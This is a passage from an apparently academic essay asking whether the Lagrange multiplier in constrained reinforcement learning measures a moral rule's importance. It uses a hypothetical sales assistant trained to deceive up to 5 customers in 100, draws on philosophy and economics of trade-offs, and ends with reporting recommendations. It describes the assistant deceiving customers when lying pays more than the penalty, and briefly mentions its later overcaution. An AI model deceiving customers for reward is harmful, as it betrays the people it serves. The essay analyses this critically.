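Most of the evidence for better controllers concerns behaviour during training. Stooke and colleagues mainly measure total violations over the whole run, and Zhang and colleagues, who developed the disturbance-rejecting controller, present their reductions in violations as improvements in safety throughout training. Evidence about the finished policies is weaker. In a limited comparison of final policies, Spoor and colleagues found no advantage for PID control over dual ascent. Hou and colleagues also tested final policies, but in one of their tasks, which used a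 four-legged robot, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the recorded updates, so it can't explain much of that robot's behaviour.

How much violations during training matter depends on whether the customers are real. If the sales assistant practises on simulated customers, its early violations harm nobody, and the company can judge the method by the assistant it releases. If it learns from real conversations, the 1,200 deceptions in the windup example affect real people, and the assistant's later overcaution doesn't help them.

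## Whether the price measures how much a rule matters

Suppose the sales company's training has gone well. The multiplier has settled at 3, the assistant deceives 5 customers in 100, and one more deception would gain 3 units of reward. It is still unclear whether the multiplier has anything to do with how much honesty matters. The best argument that it does starts from how a careful company would choose its budget.

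Suppose the company thinks each further deception is worse than the last, and ranks outcomes by R − 0.3C², where R is the reward and C is the number of deceptions per 100 conversations. Policy A, which deceives nobody, scores 60, and so does Policy B (90 − 30). The even mixture of the two scores 75 − 7.5 = 67.5, the highest score on the return–cost frontier, so the company sets its budget at 5. At that point it counts a further deception as a loss of 3 (the slope of 0.3C² at C = 5), and the deception would also add 3 to the reward. The two figures have to match, because if a further deception added more to the reward than the loss the company counted, a larger budget would have scored higher, and if it added less, a smaller one would have.

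More generally, if the frontier is smooth and the company ranks outcomes by a smooth function U(R, C), its best budget satisfies the following condition whenever that budget is above zero:

V′(d) = −(∂U/∂C) / (∂U/∂R).

The left side is the shadow price, and the right side is the reward the company would consider just enough to make up for one more deception. The multiplier would then measure how heavily the company weighs honesty against reward, at least at that budget.

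The argument assumes that the company can trade honesty against reward at some rate, and that a constraint in an optimisation problem is a fair model of a moral rule. It also assumes that a rule with a higher price matters more, and that putting a number on the trade doesn't change what the rule means.

### Trading one principle for another

The idea that moral principles have exchange rates is much older than constrained reinforcement learning. In *Political Argument*, Barry (1965) analysed political values as things that people trade off against each other, as shoppers do with goods. The tool for this is the *indifference curve*, which joins all the combinations that a person judges equally good. Its slope is the rate at which the person would give up one thing for another.

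In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) cites Barry for the device and draws such curves for two principles, one favouring more total satisfaction in a society and the other equality. The less equality there is, the more extra satisfaction is needed to make up for a further small loss of equality.

*Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory* (Carter 2005) develops an example of Barry's about food. A diner with three potatoes and no grapes might accept five grapes for one potato, want twenty for the second, and refuse any number for the last. Carter thinks moral values often work this way. Many environmentalists believe that some losses of natural ecosystems are too great for any human gain to offset, and many of them also believe that some human losses are too great for any gain to ecosystems to offset.

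Carter holds that such conflicts still have a best outcome, which is the point where the highest attainable indifference curve touches the frontier of what is possible. With more than two values, the curves become surfaces, but the condition is the same. The sales company's budget of 5 follows from the same condition.

Hoberg and Baumgärtner (2014), in *Value pluralism, trade-offs and efficiencies*, distinguish which combinations of values are feasible from which are desirable, a distinction they trace to Barry. The frontier shows which combinations are feasible, and the indifference curves show which are desirable. The multiplier is the slope of the frontier, so we can use it to learn about the indifference curves only if someone has chosen the budget so that the frontier is tangent to one of them.

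Even then, the rate holds only for small changes around 5 deceptions. Under the company's ranking, one more deception counts as a loss of 3 when there are already 5, a loss of 6 when there are 10, and a loss of 12 when there are 20. The training objective R − λC subtracts the same amount for every deception.

Rawls points out that a person's curves can predict their judgements without showing that those judgements are reasonable. Two people can accept the same principles and weigh them very differently. Rawls doesn't think it irrational to balance principles by intuition, and allows that there may be no alternative. But he thinks that without ethical criteria for the weights, people who disagree about them have no way to reason further about their disagreement. A multiplier of 3 could therefore describe the company's weighting exactly without giving anyone a reason to share it.

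### Comparisons without an exchange rate

The philosopher Joseph Raz denied that all goods can be traded at a rate. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs his argument about friendship and money. Most people would refuse to give up a friend for money and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might. Raz regards these reactions as part of being a friend, and he concludes that friends must believe friendship and money can't be compared. The belief behind the reactions can't be that money is better than friendship, or equally good. Nor can it be that friendship is better, because people who believed that should be glad to buy friends, and they aren't.

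The same argument would apply to honesty. If a company would lie to a customer for some price, it arguably isn't being honest with that customer even when nobody offers that price.

Chang replies that someone can think friendship and money are comparable, and judge a friendship to be worth more than a dollar, and still be a good friend. They would not be a good friend if they were willing to sell the friendship for a dollar. This seems right, and the same distinction applies to the sales company. It can judge that a customer's trust is worth more than 3 units of profit without being any less honest. Selling that trust for 3 units would make it less honest, and the assistant does something close to that.

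In the later *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang distinguishes two ideas that Raz treats as one. Two things are *incommensurable* if no single unit measures the value of both. They are *incomparable* if no comparison, such as "better than," holds between them. Justice and mercy may have no common unit, but a policy of proportionate punishment still does more for a state's legitimacy than one parking officer's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Chang also argues that the options in typical hard choices can be compared.

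This reply defends the claim that the values can be compared, but an exchange rate requires more than comparability. Chang accepts that cost–benefit analysis is at best a crude guide where values have no common unit. In principle, the company could get a rate without such a unit if it could rank every pair of outcomes or call them equally good. It could then look for the amount of reward that makes an outcome with one more deception exactly as good as the original.

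There may be no such amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Raz's example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. According to the *small-improvement argument*, if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either. The sales company might find that policy A, with a reward of 60 and no deceptions, is neither better nor worse than the mixture, with a reward of 75 and 5 deceptions. If it still finds neither better when the mixture's reward rises to 76, they weren't equally good at 75.

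Chang thinks such options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang argues that they are comparable through a series of small steps. Applied to the company, the argument would begin with an outcome that has 5 deceptions and a reward of 61, which is clearly worse than policy A. Raising the reward by one unit shouldn't make a comparable outcome incomparable, so the mixture, reached after fourteen such steps, is still comparable with A. This reasoning is open to doubt, since many small changes can add up to a change of kind. The philosopher John Broome and others instead think that one of the three ordinary relations holds but that it is vague which one.

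Parity and vagueness affect the multiplier in much the same way. Suppose the company would clearly accept another deception for more than 6 units of reward and clearly refuse for less than 2, but has no settled view in between. Prices of 3 and 5 are then both compatible with its values. The encyclopedia also describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If that is right, a budget with a price of 3 reflects a permissible preference, and another company with equally good judgement could have chosen differently.

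Another objection is that a single rate may not suit every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), David Wiggins calls two values incommensurable if there is no general way in which they trade off in all the situations where they conflict. Using a single λ assumes that there is one. If each deception has a cost of 1 and λ is 3, a lie about a delivery date and a lie about whether a food contains nuts both receive a penalty of 3.

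The designer can remove this absurdity by scoring severity, so that the lie about nuts counts as, say, 500 deceptions, but somebody has to choose that number before training begins. The cost function then contains the most important moral comparison, and the multiplier just converts the result into reward.

### A limit on the total and a limit on each act

Even if honesty and reward have an exchange rate, a budget may be the wrong model of a moral rule. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasts two ways of taking rights seriously. One is to minimize the total number of violations. The other is to treat rights as *side constraints*, which no one may violate even when doing so would reduce that total.

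A budget is a limit on a total. Suppose the company's budget covers two assistants together, and one is about to deceive five customers. The other can prevent this by telling a manager a lie that gets the first taken off the phones. The lie reduces the total by four, so the budget favours it, although a side constraint forbids it. The budget is also more lenient than minimising violations, because it gives the company no reason to go below 5.

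White (2011), in *Returning Dignity to Economics*, argues that economic models can include the stricter kind of rule. Kant distinguished *perfect duties*, such as the duty not to lie, which allow no exceptions, from *imperfect duties*, such as the duty to help others, which allow some latitude. White treats perfect duties as constraints in the standard model of choice and imperfect duties as preferences, which people can trade off against other aims.

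By this standard, a budget of 5 deceptions is an odd hybrid, because it has the form of a constraint but treats honesty as something the company can partly give up. A budget suits an imperfect duty better. For example, the company could require the assistant to spend at least 5 conversations in 100 helping people who will never buy anything. The multiplier would be the sales lost per extra such conversation, and nobody could complain that the rule covered only an average, because no particular caller was entitled to the help.

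White also criticises policies that make one party worse off because another gains more, arguing that they treat the first party merely as a means. The five permitted deceptions follow this pattern, with the company gaining. White concedes that even a model with the right constraints is superficial, because applying a duty to a particular case takes judgement, which no formula can capture.

The best defense of the method is that a designer can still impose a side constraint by setting the budget to zero or removing the forbidden actions from the assistant's options. But the multiplier then can't measure how much the rule matters, because any λ of 3 or more is optimal with a budget of zero, and there is no λ if the forbidden actions are removed.

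Even an absolute prohibition has a shadow price in the sense of lost reward, although nobody has agreed to relax the rule in exchange for that reward. The existence of a shadow price is therefore no evidence that a rule's author would make such a trade.

### Rules that give way when enough is at stake

Nozick left open whether someone may violate a side constraint to prevent a catastrophe. *Threshold deontology* holds that they may. It forbids lying to make a sale, however profitable, but may allow a lie that would save many lives.

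Zamir and Medina give this position a mathematical form in *Law, Economics, and Morality*. They object that ordinary cost–benefit analysis judges acts and rules only by their outcomes. In a later chapter, *Deontological Morality and Economic Analysis of Law* (2017), they write that welfare economics in its basic form gives no intrinsic value to prohibitions on lying, promise-breaking or harming people. They propose adding such prohibitions to the analysis through *threshold functions*, which set how much good must be at stake before an act that infringes a constraint is permissible.

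In the simplest case, an infringement is permissible only if its net benefit is greater than a fixed threshold T. This looks just like training with a multiplier, where a deception pays only if it gains more than λ. The resemblance ends when circumstances change. The next table compares a threshold of 4 with a budget of 5, for different gains from deceiving the 10 most tempting customers in every 100. (For another 20 customers, the gain is 0.5.)

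| Gain per tempting customer | Deceptions with a threshold of 4 | Deceptions with a budget of 5 | Optimal λ with a budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

A threshold behaves like a fixed penalty that someone has chosen for moral reasons, because it stays the same while conduct changes. A learned multiplier does almost the opposite, changing while the budget keeps conduct the same.

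A threshold can also include a fixed amount, which a multiplier alone can't. Suppose an act that deceives n people has to bring a benefit of at least 50 + 3n. Deceiving one person then requires a benefit of 53, and deceiving ten in a single act requires 80, or 8 per person. The 3 is a rate per person, like a multiplier, but the 50 applies to every deceptive act, however many people it deceives. With only a multiplier of λ = 3, deceiving ten people requires a benefit of just 30. The designer could add a fixed penalty of 50 for each deceptive act, but would have to choose that number, because the dual-ascent rule wouldn't find it.

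The most important difference is in which benefits count. Someone who thinks that saving lives can justify a lie needn't think that enough profit can. A threshold function can exclude profit and count only certain kinds of benefit, such as preventing serious harm. In the sales company's objective, profit is the only benefit weighed against lying. Raising λ increases the penalty for a lie, but no finite λ can represent the view that sales are the wrong kind of reason for lying.

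Critics often call thresholds arbitrary because it is hard to see why a benefit of 53 should justify a lie when 52 doesn't. The complaint has some force, but many useful distinctions have unclear boundaries, and cases far from the boundary can still be clear. Whoever picks the number in Zamir and Medina's functions at least has to defend it, while nobody has to defend a learned multiplier in this way because nobody picked it.

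### Grave rules that cost nothing

For the moral reading to hold, more important rules must also have higher prices. Economists have known since Adam Smith that the price of a good doesn't measure how useful it is overall. Water is far more useful than diamonds but much cheaper, because water is plentiful and a good's price reflects the value of having a little more of it.

Suppose the company has three rules for its assistant. One forbids threatening customers with violence, one limits deception, and one limits boasts such as "the best rice in town". Threats drive customers away, so the rule against them has a price of zero. The limit on deception has a price of 3. Boasting sells well and annoys hardly anyone, so the limit on it might have a price of 5. In this example, the more serious the wrong, the lower the price of the rule about it. As the earlier comparison of markets showed, a rule's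 price also changes with temptation and skill while the rule stays the same.

The multiplier doesn't measure how much reward the company would give up to prevent a threat, so a defender of the moral reading can't support it by replying that the company would surely give up a lot if it had to. The argument from the choice of budget also fails here, because it required a budget above zero. If the best budget is zero, the two sides of the condition no longer have to be equal. The company will forbid threats entirely as long as it gives each threat at least as much weight as the reward the threat would gain. Here that reward is zero or less, so the multiplier is the same whether the company counts a threat as a loss of 1 or of 1,000.

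For any rule with a budget of zero, the smallest optimal multiplier is only a lower limit on the rule's weight. We therefore learn the least from the prices of rules that a company is never willing to break.

A higher price does indicate that a company puts more weight on a rule when the companies being compared have the same customers, rewards and judge model, and both chose their budgets carefully. If one company chooses a budget of 5 and has a price of 3, while the other chooses a budget of 20 and has a price of 0.5, the first puts more weight on honesty. Its stricter budget already shows this, but the price also measures how much reward the company was prepared to lose to be stricter.

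### What a stated price does to a rule

Even an accurate price may damage the rule it describes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls it a *taboo trade-off* when people put a price on something they regard as sacred. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues had participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's life-saving transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned an administrator who chose the other needs. They thought less of one who saved the child after long thought than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between two children, they respected an administrator who took a long time to decide.

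If customers react in the same way, the company could lose their trust just by working out what a lie is worth to it, even if it then decides never to lie. But outrage at a calculation doesn't prove that the calculation is wrong. The hospital's other needs may include other patients, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on each. In a book excerpt in MIT Sloan's *New book explores the economic limits of a moral life*, the economists Augustin Landier and David Thesmar point out that people rarely discuss such tensions in polite society and so make decisions without understanding them. They argue that making a fully ethical decision requires facing its costs openly.

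Raz's distinction between direct and indirect exchanges, as Chang explains it, suggests why both sides are partly right. People who would never take cash to end a friendship move away from friends for better-paid jobs. Many people would refuse a lump sum for exposure to a known carcinogen but accept a higher wage for work that involves the same exposure. For Raz, taking cash to end a friendship symbolises a lack of respect for the friend, while moving for work is part of balancing the different things in a life.

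A company makes an indirect exchange when it checks its assistant for lies but eventually stops paying for more checks. It accepts that some deceptions will get through, as a hospital accepts that some patients will die who could have been saved with more money. Training the assistant on R − 3C is much closer to a direct exchange, because the assistant learns to tell any lie that adds more than 3 to its reward. The figure 3 could occur in both cases, so the objection applies more to how the company uses the figure than to the figure itself.

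The best-known evidence that a price can change conduct comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of more than ten minutes. The monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels. Late collections rose and settled at about twice their original level, and they stayed high after the centres abolished the fine in week 17. There was no such rise at the other four centres, which never had a fine.

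One natural explanation is that parents had seen punctuality as something they owed the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. If so, the centres' mistake was to state a price, and withdrawing the fine didn't bring the obligation back.

The day-care study is weaker evidence against multipliers than it first appears. The fine was small and fixed, whereas dual ascent would have kept raising it until lateness fell to the permitted level. A policy that learns only from reward and cost also has no prior sense of obligation for a price to displace, but the people around the assistant do. If managers read in a report that each deception prevented costs 3 units of profit, they may begin to treat deception as an ordinary business expense, and the day-care result suggests that deleting the figure from the next report wouldn't undo this. That managers would react like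 the parents is a guess, because the parents paid the fine themselves.

### Cost, worth and the price someone accepted

The company's multiplier of 3 could measure how much reward the rule against deception takes away, how much the rule is worth, or how much reward the company agreed to give up for it.

Despite these objections, the multiplier can still be read as the reward given up at the margin to follow a rule. This reading addresses Hoberg and Baumgärtner's question of what is feasible, so it doesn't require honesty and profit to be comparable in value. It applies to an absolute prohibition as well as to a budget, and it is consistent with the rule against threats, which matters a great deal even though following it gives up no reward. It requires only the technical conditions under which an optimal multiplier is a shadow price, and it covers only the next deception, not the rule as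 a whole.

The multiplier λ doesn't measure how much a rule matters. The simplest reason is that it depends on the rewards, the count of deceptions and the budget, but not on the harm to customers. If the company's rewards, count and budget stay the same, λ is 3 whether each deception costs the customer one dollar or their savings. A careful company would tighten its budget if customers stood to lose their savings, but it would do so because it had already judged that harm to be worse.

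Calling the multiplier a price the company accepted requires knowing something about how the company made its decision. Most designers choose a budget before training and see the multiplier afterwards, if at all. A company that did this accepted a limit of 5 deceptions, but it can't have accepted a price it didn't know. If it sees that the multiplier is 3, is free to change the budget and keeps it at 5, then it has turned down 3 units of reward for one more deception and has also declined to give up 3 units to prevent one.

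If the company weighs every deception equally, the weight it gives each one could be any of the optimal multipliers for the budget it keeps. Keeping a budget of 5 therefore reveals the weight exactly, because that budget has only one optimal multiplier, while keeping a budget of 10 or zero only narrows the weight to a range.

Even an accepted price may not reflect anyone's considered view of how much honesty matters. Rawls observes that existing wages in effect weight claims such as skill, effort and need, but that power and influence shape this weighting, so it may not match anyone's idea of a fair wage. A budget of 5 deceptions could arise the same way if the sales department wanted 30, the lawyers wanted none, and the lawyers had more influence. The company would be responsible for accepting a price of 3, even if nobody in it had ever thought a customer's trust was worth 3.

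## Using the price to choose or revise the budget

A company that learns its multiplier is 3 can keep its budget of 5 deceptions per 100 conversations or use the multiplier to revise it. It could instead have fixed a penalty of 3 per deception and seen how many deceptions resulted. If the company knew exactly what each deception would gain, and each gained a little less than the last, the fixed budget and the fixed penalty would produce the same assistant. They produce different assistants when the company is unsure of the gains.

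### A fixed budget or a fixed penalty

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman studied this choice for a planner who can either limit pollution or tax it, but doesn't know exactly what it costs firms to pollute less. A limit fixes the amount of pollution but leaves the cost of the last reduction uncertain, while a tax does the reverse.

Suppose the sales company expects one more deception to bring in 3 when the assistant already deceives 5 customers in 100, and each further deception to bring in 0.5 less than the one before. The true gain is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than expected. With a budget of 5, the assistant deceives 5 customers in both cases. With a penalty of 3 per deception, it deceives 7 if the gain is higher and 3 if it is lower.

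Weitzman derives a formula for the average advantage of a price over a quantity. In the sales company's terms, the advantage of the penalty over the budget is

σ²(k − h) / (2k²),

where σ² is the variance of the gain (here 1), k is how fast the gain falls with each further deception (0.5), and h is how fast the harm of a further deception rises. The next table measures harm in units of reward and sets it at 3 for a further deception when there are already 5.

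| How the harm of a further deception changes | Average advantage of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Stays at 3 | +1 |
| Rises by 0.6 with each deception | −0.2 |
| Rises by 2 with each deception | −3 |

If the harm stays at 3, the penalty works better because the assistant deceives more people only when doing so gains more than the harm. If the harm rises steeply, two extra deceptions do much more harm than they gain. A budget is therefore better for rules where each further violation does much more harm than the last. Weitzman's examples include a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution, and a rescue operation where too few flights would mean disaster. The sales company would be in a similar position if a regulator withdrew its licence at 8 deceptions in 100.

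A penalty also works badly when the return–cost frontier is nearly straight, as the company's original frontier is for budgets below 10. A small error in the estimated gain can then switch the assistant between 0 and 10 deceptions.

Deception may not belong in the first row of the table. The harm to one customer doesn't depend on how many others the assistant deceives, but the company may gain more from a lie because the customer loses more. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation favours the quantity. If every extra unit the company gains is an extra unit the customer loses, the penalty's advantage of 1 becomes a disadvantage of 1, because the assistant deceives more people when deceiving them does the most harm.

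The choice matters less if the company can retrain quickly, because it can then correct a bad penalty or budget. Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a combination of the two, such as a price with a floor and a ceiling on the quantity, can do better than either alone. The company could instead make the penalty rise with the number of deceptions, in line with the harm. In the table's middle case, the assistant would then deceive about 5.9 or 4.1 customers, and the average result would be 0.45 better than with the fixed budget.

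### Relaxing a budget until its price matches

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, build a rising penalty of this kind into training. The designer chooses a nominal budget d and a *relaxation cost* h(u), which is the charge for loosening the budget by u. The charge is zero at u = 0, and its slope h′(u) never falls as u grows. Training then looks for the policy and the relaxation that together

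maximise R(π) − h(u), subject to C(π) ≤ d + u.

If the best relaxation is above zero, it satisfies

h′(u) = λ*(d + u).

The left side is the marginal cost of relaxing the rule, and the right side is the rule's price at the relaxed budget. They must be equal by the same reasoning the company used to choose its budget, when it weighed each further deception against the reward.

With a nominal budget of zero and h(u) = 0.3u², training maximises R − 0.3C². This is the ranking the company used earlier, so the relaxed budget is again 5. The next table shows the result for other relaxation costs.

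| Relaxation cost | Relaxed budget | Price | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6u² | 2.5 | 3 | 67.5 |
| 0.3u² | 5 | 3 | 75 |
| 0.1u² | 10 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.01u² | 25 | 0.5 | 97.5 |

The training program adjusts the relaxation along with the multiplier:

u ← max(0, u + ηᵤ(λ − h′(u))),

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d − u)).

The budget loosens while λ is above the marginal relaxation cost and tightens while λ is below it. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the relaxation cost is linear. For example, a relaxation cost of 3u has a slope of 3 everywhere. An extremely steep relaxation cost leaves the nominal budget almost unchanged.

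*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) proves the same condition for constrained Markov decision processes. The proof requires some policy strictly inside a relaxed budget, which is easier to guarantee than one strictly inside the nominal budget. The paper tests the method on a larger version of the earlier monitoring problem, in which the robot had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas but could not meet both minimums. With relaxation, the robot divided its time among these two areas and a third where it earned reward, whereas without relaxation it neglected the third.

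Relaxation therefore stops a multiplier from growing without limit when a budget is impossible to meet, but it can hide why the budget was impossible. In an earlier example, the judge model wrongly flagged 6 honest conversations in every 100, so no assistant could meet a budget of 5. With a relaxation cost of 0.3u², the budget would loosen to 10 and λ would settle at 3. A reader couldn't tell from those two numbers that 6 of the 10 counted deceptions were the judge's mistakes.

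An engineer may cap λ only to keep training stable, but the cap also relaxes the rule. *Everywhere Learning* shows that capping multipliers is equivalent to penalizing violations beyond the budget at a constant rate. In the earlier example with a budget of 5, the assistant still deceived 10 customers when λ was capped at 2, because each of those deceptions gained 3 and the penalty could not exceed 2.

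### Loosening a rule because it is expensive

Resilient learning loosens a rule more when following it loses more reward. Suppose the company sells both insurance and groceries, and each deception gains 6 in reward in insurance and 1 in groceries. With a nominal budget of zero and a relaxation cost of 0.3u² for each product, training permits 10 deceptions per 100 insurance conversations and about 1.7 per 100 grocery conversations. Insurance customers get less protection because deceiving them earns more reward.

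Something similar happened when Hounie and colleagues experimented with *federated learning*, in which many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model without pooling their data. A constraint kept each client's error close to the average, and the researchers relaxed it at the same quadratic cost for every client. Training loosened it most for clients with many examples from rare classes. In one test on images of clothing, 94% of clients had higher accuracy than clients of the same rank under the strict constraint. The largest gain was 2.6 percentage points, and the largest loss was 19.4. Hounie and colleagues present this as the intended result, in which a few outliers lose accuracy so that the majority can gain. They also found that the strict constraint didn't fully protect the outliers, some of which had larger violations on new data than under the relaxed one.

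The natural reply to the objection is that the relaxation cost encodes how important the rule is. If the company thinks insurance customers deserve the same protection as grocery customers, it can make the relaxation cost for insurance six times as steep, and both groups will then face about 1.7 deceptions per 100 conversations. This is a good reply if someone has thought about the relaxation cost, but a quadratic cost is a common choice because it makes the calculation easy. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), for example, a quadratic cost makes the relaxation equal to λ divided by a constant.

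A quadratic cost also makes training loosen a binding moral rule at least slightly, because its slope is zero at u = 0. The designer may not intend this. To avoid it, the company could set h(u) = 4u + 0.3u². The rule then stays at its nominal budget until its price exceeds 4. At a price of 6, the company permits about 3.3 deceptions beyond that budget. A large enough gain will still loosen the rule under any finite relaxation cost of this kind.

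Relaxing requirements with high multipliers makes more sense when the requirements are guesses. In another experiment, Hounie and colleagues required an image classifier to recognise digits after rotations, shifts and changes of size, without knowing which occurred in the data. On shifted digits, the strict requirements reduced accuracy from 94.64% to 93.74%, and the relaxed ones raised it to 95.21%. A requirement that was hard to satisfy was probably a poor fit for the data. But the profit from deceiving insurance customers is not evidence that the rule against deceiving them is mistaken.

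### The cost of saving a year of life

Governments have dealt with unequal prices for much longer, in rules that protect health and safety. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 interventions in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

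| Type of intervention | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| All | $42,000 |
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 |

These are average costs for whole interventions, so they aren't quite shadow prices, but many economists draw the same conclusion from them. The $2.8 million that saves one life-year through a typical toxin control would save about 147 life-years through typical medical care. Tengs and John Graham calculated in 1996 that moving money to the most cost-effective interventions could save about 60,000 more American lives a year. For example, controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life per decade, according to a report from the think tank NCPA.

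The same argument applies to the company's two markets. If each has a budget of 10 deceptions, the prices are 6 in insurance and 1 in groceries. Permitting one more deception in insurance and six fewer in groceries would leave the reward unchanged and reduce the total permitted from 20 to 15.

The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman, who wrote *Priceless* (2004), dispute the claim that unequal prices waste lives. They point out that many of the most expensive rules in such lists never took effect, so there is no money to move, and that a factory that stops paying for pollution control doesn't give the savings to a hospital. They also argue that the estimates make environmental rules look too expensive, because analysts count only deaths, leaving out illness and damage to nature, and usually discount future lives. At 5% a year, a life-year saved 20 years from now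 counts as 0.38 of one saved today, which makes a rule against a slow-acting carcinogen look 2.7 times as expensive.

These replies cast doubt on the figures and on whether the money could move, but they don't refute the underlying argument. A hospital that controls its own budget can move money between treatments, and the sales company can change both of its budgets. But if a lie about insurance can make a family lose its home, six fewer lies about rice may not make up for one more about insurance.

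### Economists and philosophers on carbon prices

Many economists want to tax each ton of carbon dioxide at a rate equal to the harm it does. Weitzman's later paper explains why researchers generally favour a tax over a cap for carbon dioxide. The harm depends on the total stock in the atmosphere, and emissions over five or ten years add little to that stock, so the harm per ton hardly changes in that time.

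*The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher, 2024) reviews the moral objections and distinguishes between using a price to choose how much pollution to allow and using it to enforce a target chosen on other grounds. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to the first use because it treats nature as replaceable by any goods of the same cash value. A government can accept this objection and still use a tax for enforcement, since a uniform price leads firms to make the cheapest reductions first.

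If the sales company sets its budget at 5 deceptions because the price given by its multiplier equals the harm at that point, it has traded honesty against profit. If it chooses 5 for another reason, the multiplier may be only a tool for training.

Critics doubt that the two uses stay separate. Jonathan Aldred argues that putting a price on something creates a rival account of its value, even if the price was meant only for enforcement. In the sales company, a manager who sees the multiplier may ask why the company gives up so much profit for one honest conversation. Michael Sandel argues that a fee, unlike a fine, is just a price and expresses no disapproval, and that pollution permits let rich countries pass their obligations to others. Heutel and Kelleher reply that this depends largely on whether the overall policy is just, including how it distributes income and the burdens of pollution.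 The evidence on how prices affect attitudes is mixed. In one study they cite, public support for a garbage tax rose after the tax took effect.

Heutel and Kelleher found little philosophical work on whether taxes and caps differ morally. In one exception, Kian Mintz-Woo argues that prices are slightly better in theory because a permit system fixes total emissions, so one person's voluntary restraint leaves a permit for someone else. A budget for deception has the same drawback. When the sales assistant learned a better honest method for its most tempting conversations, the gain from deceiving those customers fell from 3 to 1. With a budget of 5 it still deceived 5 of them, but with a fixed penalty of 3 it would have deceived none.

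The comparison with carbon is limited because moving deceptions from groceries to insurance changes who suffers. Moving emissions from one firm to another doesn't, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it.

### What to report with a multiplier

People outside the team that trained the assistant can do little with a multiplier of 3 unless the company also publishes the information needed to interpret it. The next table uses invented training results to show what a usable report could look like.

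| Item | Entry for the sales assistant |
|---|---|
| Units | Profit in dollars; 1 point per conversation that the judge model labels deceptive; no rescaling in training |
| Budget | 5 per 100 conversations, fixed before training; measured rate 4.9 |
| Case distribution | A deception gains 3 in 10% of conversations, 0.5 in 20% and nothing in 70% |
| Frontier near the budget | Reward of 72, 75 and 78 at budgets of 4, 5 and 6; slope drops to 0.5 at 10 |
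| Spread across runs | Ten runs; final λ from 2.7 to 3.4; deceptions from 3 to 8 |
| Path of λ | Started at 0, peaked at 4.2, stayed between 2.8 and 3.2 for the last 200 updates; never reached the cap of 16 |

The entry on units should include the judge's error rates, because if the judge misses half of all deceptions, the price per real deception is half the reported price. The entry on the budget should state any relaxation cost, because otherwise a company could present a relaxed budget as the one it originally intended.

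Readers can use the case distribution to tell when the price is out of date. If the company starts selling insurance, where a deception gains 6, they will know that the old price doesn't cover those customers. The distribution should also show who the deceived customers are, if the company can find out.

The frontier matters most to anyone who wants to change the budget. A manager who had only the multiplier might expect a budget of 20 to add 45 to the reward, when it would add 20. To get the frontier, the company has to train assistants at several nearby budgets. If it can't afford to, it should say that the multiplier applies only to very small changes. Deciding whether to change the budget also requires an estimate of the harm one more deception would do, which the multiplier doesn't include.

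*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that small implementation choices can determine whether training converges, and recommends publishing the code, settings and random seeds. A company that reports a multiplier should also report how much both λ and the violation rate vary across training runs, since runs with almost the same λ can differ widely in conduct. It should also identify which run produced the assistant it released, because that assistant's violation rate can differ from the average. For example, ten runs might average 5 deceived customers in 100 while the released assistant deceives 8.

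The path of λ during training shows whether its final value had settled. A final value of 3 could mean that λ had stayed near 3 for 200 updates, or that it was still falling from 100 when training stopped.
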